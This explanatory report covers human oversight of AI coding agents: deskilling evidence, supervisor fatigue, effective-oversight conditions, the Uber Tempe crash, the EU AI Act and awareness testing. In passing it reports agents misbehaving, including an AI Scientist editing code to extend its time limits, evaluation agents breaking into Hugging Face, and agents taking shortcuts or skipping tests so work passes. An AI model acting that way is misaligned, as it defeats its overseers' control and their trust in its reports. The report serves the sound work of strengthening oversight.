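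Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without the software. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before it arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Allowing for chance, the drop could plausibly have been between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients included more men, and doctors find more adenomas in men, so this should have raised the detection rate. But the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and doctors in a hurry find less. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination also stayed the same.

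The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop was larger at centres with higher starting rates, and concluded that even highly skilled doctors could be affected. But a centre that starts high partly by luck will tend to fall back anyway, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI help. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

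| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it, though the results don't rule out a modest decline. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain the lost skill some time after they stop using AI. That would not help Ruth much, because she uses agents every week and is in the position of the Polish doctors.

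A third study complicates this explanation. According to the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years as they did examinations both with and without AI, and found no decline in their performance without it. The study took place at a single centre, and the research team included developers of the software.

These doctors still moved the camera and looked at every image themselves. A developer who delegates a bug fix may not write or read any of the code, so she gets far less practice than they did. This is a reason to expect developers to lose more skill than the doctors, but none of these studies measured skill loss in developers.

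### Learning with AI help

Supervisors also use agents for work they have never done. One developer, for example, released a feature in a programming language he had barely started learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what people learn in that situation. They had 52 mostly junior engineers complete tasks with Trio, a programming library new to all of them. One group could use AI assistance and the other coded by hand.

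The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter fewer correct answers, though reports often describe it as 17% lower. It was widest in debugging, a skill supervisors need when an agent's work breaks. The AI group was not significantly faster either.

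How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But people chose these approaches themselves, and engineers who ask good questions may learn more with or without AI. The trial was also short, and it showed that people learned less about something new, not that they lost a skill they already had.

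Other experiments have found that AI can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI during a study session scored higher on a later test without it. They learned about a quarter more from the session than the other students, and part of the gain remained a week later. However, they were more likely to break the rules on the first test.

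Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did even better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. Fan concludes that the result probably depends on who does the thinking, though the experiments have not established this.

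The evidence over longer periods is only correlational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Programmers whose practice records showed stronger signs of relying on AI improved more slowly, except for those with links to elite contests.

Ruth's easiest precaution is to do some of the thinking before she delegates. She can write down what she believes is causing the double charge, then ask agent A to explain the cause before it writes a fix. If the explanations differ, she learns something about the code.

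### Does a supervisor need to be able to do the task herself?

Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code sessions suggests that understanding the problem matters more than being able to code. A language model read each session and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never used the programming language could count as an expert if she stated the accounting rules exactly and caught a case the program mishandled.

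Users rated as novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the others. Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

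Novices gained most of the benefit by the time they reached intermediate skill. If the same is true of oversight, supervisors need only a working knowledge of the task, which is much easier to maintain than mastery.

But the study counted a session as a verified success if it met the user's goal and there was firm evidence of this, such as passing tests, saved changes or the user's confirmation. By that standard, agent B's gift card work could have counted as a success even though the shop accepted expired cards. A supervisor who can't read code may confirm more successes because she sees fewer faults. The ratings are also partly circular, because correcting Claude counted as a sign of expertise and corrections can themselves improve the result.

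So the answer depends on which mistakes the supervisor has to catch. Someone from the finance department could check that agent A refunds the right customers, and might do it better than Ruth, but would probably not notice that the agent had written customers' names into an error log. At least one of the people who approve a change to payment code should be able to write that change themselves.

### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

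Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi combine concerns about fatigue and loss of skill into one argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They support some steps with evidence about agents and others with research on other kinds of systems.

| Step in the argument | What supports it |
| --- | --- |
| Good oversight requires attention, situational awareness, critical judgement and knowledge of the task | Decades of research on other automation |
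| Long use of automated systems weakens these abilities | Studies of other automation and of chatbots, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI |
| Supervisors of agents take shortcuts and grow distant from the work | Interviews with developers who use agents, and developers' own accounts |
| Overseeing agents therefore makes people worse at overseeing them | Inference from the steps above |
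| Tired approvals then teach agents to produce work that is easy to approve | Inference, partly from chatbots that flatter their users |

Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's reactions, such as whether they approve an answer. If a tired supervisor approves anything that reads smoothly, training can reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These unintentionally make the next supervisor less careful.

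The fourth step of the argument is the weakest because it does not separate the effect of overseeing from the effect of not practising. The Polish doctors may have lost skill because software did some of the looking for them. If so, a developer who delegates everything and never checks it would lose at least as much skill as one who supervises carefully. The remedy would then be to do some of the work by hand rather than to supervise less. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would have to follow supervisors for months and compare those who practise with those who don't.

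Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections, including that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while a longer plan is under way. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

The first reply shows that supervising agents is harder, but not that people can't learn it. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often and approve fewer steps one by one. This may be a useful adaptation, but it doesn't show that they can still debug the code themselves.

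Mitchell and colleagues agree with critics that better explanations and records would help, but not that they would solve the problem. People need judgement to use an explanation, and a persuasive one can make them trust a wrong answer. The browser-agent experiment supports this, since people using its improved display were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. Software also can't decide that someone has worked too long or lacks the right knowledge. Fixed limits are a partial exception, because they apply however tired Ruth is.

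To the claim that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, they reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

### Breaks, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation and regular work without AI, but they did not test these measures on supervisors of agents. Scheduling the measures in advance avoids relying on the supervisor's judgement at the time, which is useful because a tired person may be slow to notice that she is tired.

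**Breaks** are the easiest measure. Vigilance research supports them indirectly, and many people in the BCG survey said they had to step away from their computers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, whom Rogelberg also cites, advise pausing before a difficult decision. Before a break, Ruth should pause her agents or ask a colleague to cover, so that she doesn't come back to even more reading.

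**Rotation** gives one supervisor a rest and ensures that a second person knows the work. The inspection experiments suggest that taking turns can avoid the loafing seen when people share a job, but each turn in those experiments was a single image. With agents, every change of supervisor requires a handover and time to catch up. Ruth needed 22 minutes to catch up on one agent after two hours away, so changing supervisors every hour would waste much of the day.

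**Time without supervision duty** is a period when a person has no agents running and isn't expected to answer their questions. The Berkeley researchers similarly recommend confining AI work to one block of the day. They studied a 200-person technology company for eight months and found that AI increased people's workload. The gauge experiments also suggest that people watch machines badly while doing other demanding work. But neither study tested this remedy, which also means running fewer agents.

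**Unassisted practice** is the best-justified way to preserve skill, but nobody knows how much is enough. The Polish doctors averaged about 34 unassisted examinations each in the three months after the software arrived, or two to three a week, and their detection rate still fell. The Norwegian doctors, who kept their skill, had gone back to working entirely without AI. A developer might therefore get more from an occasional week without agents than from an hour without them every day, though this is a guess from two small groups of doctors.

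The practice should resemble the work the supervisor has to judge. Ruth would learn more from tracking down a real fault in the payment code than from solving programming puzzles.

### A week for a team of four

Suppose Ruth and Colin work with two other developers, Ines and Marek, and each usually supervises three agents. Their week could look like this:

| | Supervising agents | Not supervising |
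| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Colin, Ines, Marek | Ruth works on her design document |
| Tuesday | Ruth, Ines, Marek | Colin does his own work |
| Wednesday | Ruth, Colin, Marek | Ines does her own work |
| Thursday | Ruth, Colin, Ines | Marek does his own work |
| Friday morning | Ruth, Colin | Ines and Marek each fix a bug without AI |
| Friday afternoon | Ines, Marek | Ruth and Colin each fix a bug without AI |

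Everyone closes or pauses their sessions before a day off from supervision, so only Friday's lunchtime changeover requires a handover. During each half-day of supervising, they pause their agents and take a ten-minute break. On Fridays they pick bugs to work on in the parts of the shop where they approve agents' changes.

If all four would otherwise supervise all week, this plan reduces their supervision from 40 half-days to 28. The largest drawback is that the agents run about 30% less. Practice takes 16 of the team's 160 working hours, although the shop gets four bug fixes from it. The breaks add up to a little under five hours.

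The evidence is thin, so a team could reasonably start with the breaks and the Friday practice, and add the free days if people are still struggling. Either version needs the manager's support. If the manager judges the team by how many changes it merges, the team will probably drop the practice first, which is why Mitchell and colleagues want to remove targets that reward sheer output.

The team can also learn from how long the Friday bugs take to fix. If Ruth spends three hours on a bug she would have fixed in an hour last year, her skills may have faded, or agents may have rewritten that part of the shop since she last worked on it. Either way, she should spend more time with that code before she approves another change to it.

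## How oversight fails when it exists only on paper

Oversight is nominal when an organisation assigns someone to oversee a system but that person cannot, or in practice does not, detect and correct its failures. For example, the team's weekly plan could list Ruth as supervising three agents on Tuesday even if she had no right to stop them or spent the whole day in workshops. The manager could still show the shop's owner the plan as evidence that someone keeps the agents from doing harm. Nominal oversight can be worse than having no overseer, because colleagues may stop looking for problems they believe Ruth is catching.

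### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight. It argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is a supervisor's ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. Someone who can only watch doesn't have it, nor does someone whose stop button is broken. With AI agents, a control can fail in less obvious ways. For example, a limit gives the person who set it little power if the agent can rewrite it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a case at the company Sakana AI, which set time limits for experiments run by its research agent, the AI Scientist. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

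Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. Ruth had the power to answer agent A's question about refunds, but she could not use it while the question was hidden behind her document.

Self-control means that an overseer can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. A severely sleep-deprived person may lack it. Sterz and colleagues also give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Telling that person to concentrate is a poor remedy, because the job itself causes the inattention.

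A supervisor has fitting intentions when she wants to reduce the risks while giving other interests their proper weight. A hiring manager who must correct unfairness in an AI system's ranking, but also invite the candidates who look strongest, may not want to look too closely for unfairness. Someone who must write a report whenever she overrides the system may leave a bad result alone. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers can't prevent ill intentions, but that more satisfying work might make good ones more likely.

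These definitions leave open how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues did this deliberately because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. A manager therefore can't use the definitions to work out whether three agents and a design document are too much for one person. They are more useful for choosing a remedy, since a stop button won't help a supervisor who is in a meeting and better alerts are no use without permission to stop the agent.

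Whether a supervisor meets the conditions can also change within a day. Ruth may meet all four at 9:00, when the plans are fresh in her mind, but lose epistemic access at 10:30 when she joins a call. A company that checks the conditions only when it appoints her will not notice the change.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. If she lacks any of these through no fault of her own, it is unfair to blame her for the harm, even if her name is on the plan.

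### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened.

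The operator had to watch the road and the driving system, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet and take control in an emergency.

Uber's software relied heavily on her in an emergency. When it detected a hazard that called for hard braking, it waited one second before acting, in case of a false alarm, and did not alert her. If the strongest braking the software allowed could not prevent the crash, it sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

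The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down towards it for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road as the crash, about 23 minutes earlier.

| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 seconds | Is travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down |
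| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 3.9 seconds | Leaves a bend, after which an attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian | Is looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking, without an alert | Is looking down |
| About 1 second | Is still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
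| 0.02 seconds | Is travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars.

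The second job does not seem to have distracted the operator that night. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show no activity. Working without a colleague in the car probably mattered more. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, pairs missed as many failures as people working alone, so a second person might not have spotted the pedestrian sooner. But a colleague in the next seat would have made it harder for her to stream a show throughout the drive.

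Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but it only recorded, and supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of adequate measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's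 transportation department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

The operator had the power to brake, and could have seen the pedestrian by looking up. It is less clear whether she lacked self-control or fitting intentions. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency, but also describes the 26.5-second look as deliberate. She started the show about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip can't explain why she started it. But she had already completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and may have learned from those trips that she could get away with it. Regular checks of the videos could have helped whichever she lacked.

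### What Uber could have known beforehand

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". That is easier to see in hindsight, so it is fairer to judge Uber by what it could have known the day before.

Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its operators routinely encountered them, and it used motorised dummies to train for these encounters, but its software made no allowance for jaywalking. Uber also knew that some operators used their phones. It caught 18, but it checked so rarely that there were probably more.

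The research on complacency, including the gauge experiments, was decades old by then. The NTSB had also published its findings on a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a driver had relied too heavily on a car's automation. Uber nevertheless removed the second person from its cars and kept software that depended on the remaining person.

It could not have predicted which operator would be involved. This one had completed at least three weeks of training, had no disciplinary record at the company and had received a performance award in late 2017. But nobody seems to have watched her videos, so her clean record was weak evidence that she kept her eyes on the road.

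When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that chimes and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber could have kept the second operator all along and reviewed the existing videos at any time.

### When people noticed an intrusion by AI agents

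The Tempe operator needed to notice a problem within seconds. With AI agents, the delay can be much longer. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and news coverage of it give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
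| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

OpenAI connected the agents to the attack a week after it ended and four days after the victim made it public. OpenAI could act against the agents once it knew, so until then it had lacked epistemic access to their actions.

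Reading everything would not have been realistic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, one person would need almost five working weeks to look through them. The dates show that being in charge of the agents did not ensure that developers would be the first to notice, although they don't show how closely anyone at OpenAI was watching.

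Ruth had a similar delay on a much smaller scale with the gift card email, which the customer could easily have noticed before she did.

### When experts look and the result seems right

Oversight can also fail when people do check. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory for the research institute Data & Society. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex could perform ordinary research tasks. These reviewers should have had an easier job than most supervisors, because they knew the subject, had designed the tasks and were there to evaluate the agents.

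One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly, then average those figures across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when it examined how the agent had reached the answer.

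He also described an error that would be even harder to see. In another task, agents had to label each video frame by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Python starts counting at zero, while MATLAB starts at one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label can shift by one frame. The program still runs, and the graph looks plausible. The researcher used simple visual checks, such as whether the left and right legs alternated, but shifted labels could still pass that check.

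More detailed instructions might prevent some of these errors, but the team disagreed about how much to specify. If the prompt contained the whole method, the agent would have little left to work out, and the test would be a poor measure of its ability. A short prompt left more room for wrong assumptions. Ruth has a similar choice when she writes a plan, except that every detail she adds also takes time from her other work.

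The records can be too long to check even when the task is simple. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At the average reading speed Brysbaert reports, the messages would take half an hour to read.

Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into knowledge, observation, control and intervention. In the systems they examined, developers emphasised intervention, for example with pause buttons and approval prompts. Adding a prompt is often easier than giving people a usable account of what the agent has done, but without that account, supervisors may not know when to pause the agent.

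Knowledge and observation correspond roughly to epistemic access, and control and intervention to causal power. Self-control and intentions are not on the list, but Passi and Singh address much of the same problem through employers' duties. They recommend that organisations decide who may stop an agent and give those people training and time. They argue that oversight should count as part of the job, not an informal addition to a full workload. Their examples come from one laboratory and don't show how often such errors occur, but they show that even specialists can miss a faulty method when the answer is correct.

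### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents. Many rely on human judgement to make automated decisions safer, but the evidence suggests that people often can't provide this protection. They accept wrong recommendations and sometimes override correct ones. Green argues that the promise of oversight still reassures the public, which helps governments adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have had to fix or reject.

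Green would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and, before they use it, to provide evidence that people can oversee it.

His argument depends on whether an agency would use the same system without the promise of oversight. If so, even an overseer who catches one error in five does some good. But if the system is approved only because of that promise, a weak overseer may do more harm than good.

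An Arizona order issued 17 days before the Tempe crash required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare in writing that the cars met certain basic requirements. An operator's presence in the car was enough to exempt a company, and the state did not have to check whether that operator could stay attentive. According to the NTSB, Uber submitted no statement or application before or during its testing in Tempe, because its cars always carried at least one operator.

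In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what went wrong. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The Tempe findings fit this pattern only partly. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing causes. However, it does not assign legal blame, and it addressed all six recommendations to organisations. The operator had also broken a rule she had learned in training, so she was not simply a scapegoat. On Sterz and colleagues' account, several parties can be responsible for the same risk, so her responsibility does not reduce Uber's. But if people blame her, they may stop looking for other causes.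 If Uber had only replaced her, the next operator would also have been alone in a car that delayed braking, with a camera that nobody checked.

Ruth could end up in a similar position if her manager gave her six agents and a full day of other work, and one of the agents charged customers twice. The log would contain her approval, but probably not the manager's decision about her workload.

### The case for keeping people involved

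People sometimes catch a machine's mistakes in real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied workers who used a computer-generated risk score to screen calls to a child-welfare hotline. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But they were making the decisions themselves, not glancing at an agent while doing other work.

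Sterz and colleagues give other reasons for hope. People may be better than AI systems at judging unusual cases and weighing ethical considerations, and they can concentrate on the uncertain cases. In one approach, software decides alone when it has narrowed the options to one, and otherwise gives the person a short list. This led to more accurate decisions on certain tasks. It also leaves the person less to review, but someone who sees only the uncertain cases can't correct the software's mistakes in the cases it decides alone.

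*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that developers cannot test every sequence of an agent's actions before release, because agents are designed to handle situations that nobody has listed. This is a good reason to check agents while they work, though software can do some of the checking.

The Tempe crash supports keeping people involved, because an attentive operator would probably have prevented it or made it less severe. An organisation can keep its overseers and still meet Green's demand for evidence by showing that they catch errors under their normal workload. It could, for instance, measure how many known faults they find.

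### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including some used in hiring and education, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The shop's coding agents would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that ranked its job applicants could. If it did, the provider would have to enable the person overseeing it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Sterz and colleagues compare these five things with their own conditions.

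| What the overseer must be able to do | Related condition | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access | How many systems one person may monitor |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias) | Epistemic access and self-control | Whether awareness is enough to prevent it |
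| Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access | How much time she gets for each result |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Causal power and self-control | Whether doing so puts her behind on other work |
| Intervene or stop it safely | Causal power and self-control | Whether she will notice in time |

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The law has little direct equivalent for fitting intentions, since it regulates what people do more than what they want.

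These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

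Automation bias is the only psychological problem that Article 14 names. Sterz and colleagues find this odd, since tiredness, low motivation and other biases can also make an overseer ineffective. Being aware of automation bias also offers only modest protection, since the training in Skitka's experiment did not help people notice what the aid had missed.

The five requirements do not limit an overseer's other duties, the number of systems she oversees or the length of her shift. The broader requirements of effectiveness and support may still cover these. For example, a lawyer could argue that someone with ten seconds per applicant is not overseeing the system effectively. But Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide case by case what "effective" means, and technical standards may give only partial guidance.

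The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, identifies another gap in Article 14, which largely assumes that overseers stay competent relative to the system, even though they may lose practice as it takes over more of their work. EU data protection law has stricter rules for some decisions made by machines alone. Regulators do not accept a token human review as a way around those rules, and they expect the reviewer to have the authority to change the decision and the knowledge to assess it. Even that standard does not directly address whether the reviewer has enough time. A recruiter could have the training and authority to reject the system's ranking, but still approve it unread because she has interviews all afternoon.

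## Testing whether a supervisor is aware of what agents are doing

A recruiter who approves an agent's candidate rankings without reading them can leave the same log as one who studies each ranking, and both may tell their manager that they pay attention. A team that wants evidence of awareness therefore has to test supervisors on things it already knows the answer to. It can ask a supervisor what her agents are doing and compare her answers with the record, or plant errors in the agents' work and count how many she catches.

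### Deciding what she must notice, and how soon

The team should decide what counts as a failure before the test, or it will argue afterwards about whether a miss mattered. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) recommends goal-directed task analysis to people who test military systems. Testers interview people who know the job and list the operator's goals. They then work out which decisions each goal requires, and what the operator has to perceive, understand and predict to make each decision.

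One of the shop's goals is that customers pay only once, so Ruth has to decide whether agent A's fix is ready for release. To decide, she needs to know whether the tests ran, whether they cover a customer who clicks "pay" twice, and what else the release would change. The team then sets a deadline for each failure, the last moment when noticing it would still prevent most of the harm.

| Failure | Ruth must notice it | Reason for the deadline |
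| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A tries to reach the live payment system | Within two minutes | It may look for another way in |
| An agent stops to ask a question | Within 20 minutes | A longer wait could delay the noon release |
| Agent A plans to rename a shared field | Before it makes the change | Agent C's tests use the old name |
| Agent B skips or deletes a test | Before anyone merges its work | After that, the fault can reach customers |

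Noticing a failure after its deadline counts as a miss. Ruth doesn't have to know details that don't affect her decisions, such as how many files agent C has read.

### Pausing the work to ask about it

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, measures awareness directly. Researchers stop a simulation at random moments, hide the displays and ask people what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records, or with the judgement of an expert who knows the full situation.

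Testers can't freeze a real aircraft in flight, so they mostly use SAGAT in simulators. It is easier to use with coding agents, because Ruth can pause all three of hers without harming anything. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a version that would suit an office. Twice a day, a military training exercise paused while staff members answered a questionnaire that popped up on their screens. The questionnaire appeared at set times, but unpredictable times would be better for Ruth's team because people can prepare for a test they expect.

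According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, a SAGAT question should be relevant, clear and easy to mark right or wrong. "Are you on top of agent B's work?" is none of these. Ruth's colleagues could ask her the following instead:

| Level | Question | How to check the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Which agents are waiting for an answer from you? | Read the session logs |
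| Perception | How many tests did agent B skip in its last run? | Read the test runner's report |
| Comprehension | Which agents have changed something their plans told them to leave alone? | Compare the changed files with the plans |
| Comprehension | Which part of its test of success has agent A not met yet? | Have a colleague run the test |
| Projection | If you combined all three agents' work now, what would break? | Combine it in a separate copy |
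| Projection | Which agent will need a decision from you next, and about what? | Read the next half hour of the logs |

The right answer should sometimes be "none". The team also needs a larger pool of questions to draw from at random, because if skipped tests come up every time, Ruth will learn to check for little else.

SAGAT is the best supported of the common methods. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, which brings together 14 earlier reviews, reports that SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness, such as between two displays or between experts and beginners, in 85.5% of 152 studies. It did so in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. These numbers come from a meta-analysis by Endsley, who invented SAGAT, and they are a fair measure of the method only if the researchers were right to expect a difference.

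Reviews disagree about whether the pauses change how people work. Some warn that a pause can harm performance or alter awareness, but 11 studies looked for harm to performance or workload and none found any. The pauses would probably disturb Ruth more than a pilot in a simulator, because she also has to find her place in her document again.

### Asking without a pause

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) questions operators while they work, with their displays still visible. A signal indicates that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when she has time. The score depends on how quickly she answers correctly, because she can look up the answer.

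SPAM detected the expected differences in only 64% of studies, according to *Measuring Situation Awareness*. In six of 15 studies, it harmed performance or increased workload. It can also fail to measure awareness when it matters most, because people put off answering until they are less busy. If Ruth answers only between paragraphs, the test won't show what she knows about the agents while she is struggling with a paragraph.

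SPAM is still useful for testing a display, because Ruth doesn't need to remember which agents are waiting if she can find out in two seconds. If she scores badly when the windows are hidden but answers quickly and correctly when she can see them, the display works and she only has to look at it often enough. If she is slow even with the windows open, a better display might help.

### Why self-ratings mislead

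The easiest method is to ask people how aware they were. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had to spare. Most of the studies covered by *Measuring Situation Awareness* found no significant correlation between these ratings and scores from SAGAT or SPAM. In one study that measured accuracy and confidence separately, people with higher SART ratings were more confident but less accurate.

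People can't lower their awareness ratings to account for something they haven't noticed. Ruth read that all of agent B's tests had passed, so she would have rated her awareness as high that morning. People can also rate their awareness higher after a success, even if they were lucky. Both problems may have affected developers' ratings of ParallelPilot.

Self-ratings are more useful when paired with objective questions. If Ruth also rates how sure she is of each answer, the team can find out whether she tends to be sure when she is wrong.

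### How much awareness says about performance

A good awareness score doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will catch errors. The National Academies cite Endsley's finding that awareness predicted performance in 47 studies, but Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) criticize her method in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. She counted a study fully toward the finding if at least one of its results was statistically significant, however many were not, and she left the non-significant results out of her average correlations.

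When Bakdash and colleagues recalculated the link between awareness and performance from all 241 results reported in 38 of the papers, the average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29. The share of the variation in performance associated with awareness, which is the square of the correlation, fell from about 21% to 8%. A link remains, and *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate one. But the link is too weak for a team to assume that someone who answers the six questions well will also find a faulty refund rule, so the team has to test that separately.

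### Planting errors

Airport screeners search X-ray images for bombs, guns and knives, but rarely find one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored picture of a threat into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this means screeners see threats more often and get regular feedback on how well they detect them. Airports also use the results to measure screeners' performance.

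People search differently when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments in which people found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they also raised fewer false alarms and decided faster that an image was harmless. Eye tracking showed that they looked at fewer objects in each image. People therefore seem to search less and to need stronger evidence before they report a target.

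These experiments did not involve code, but if the same happens in code review, supervisors will miss a larger share of agents' serious errors as agents improve and those errors become rarer.

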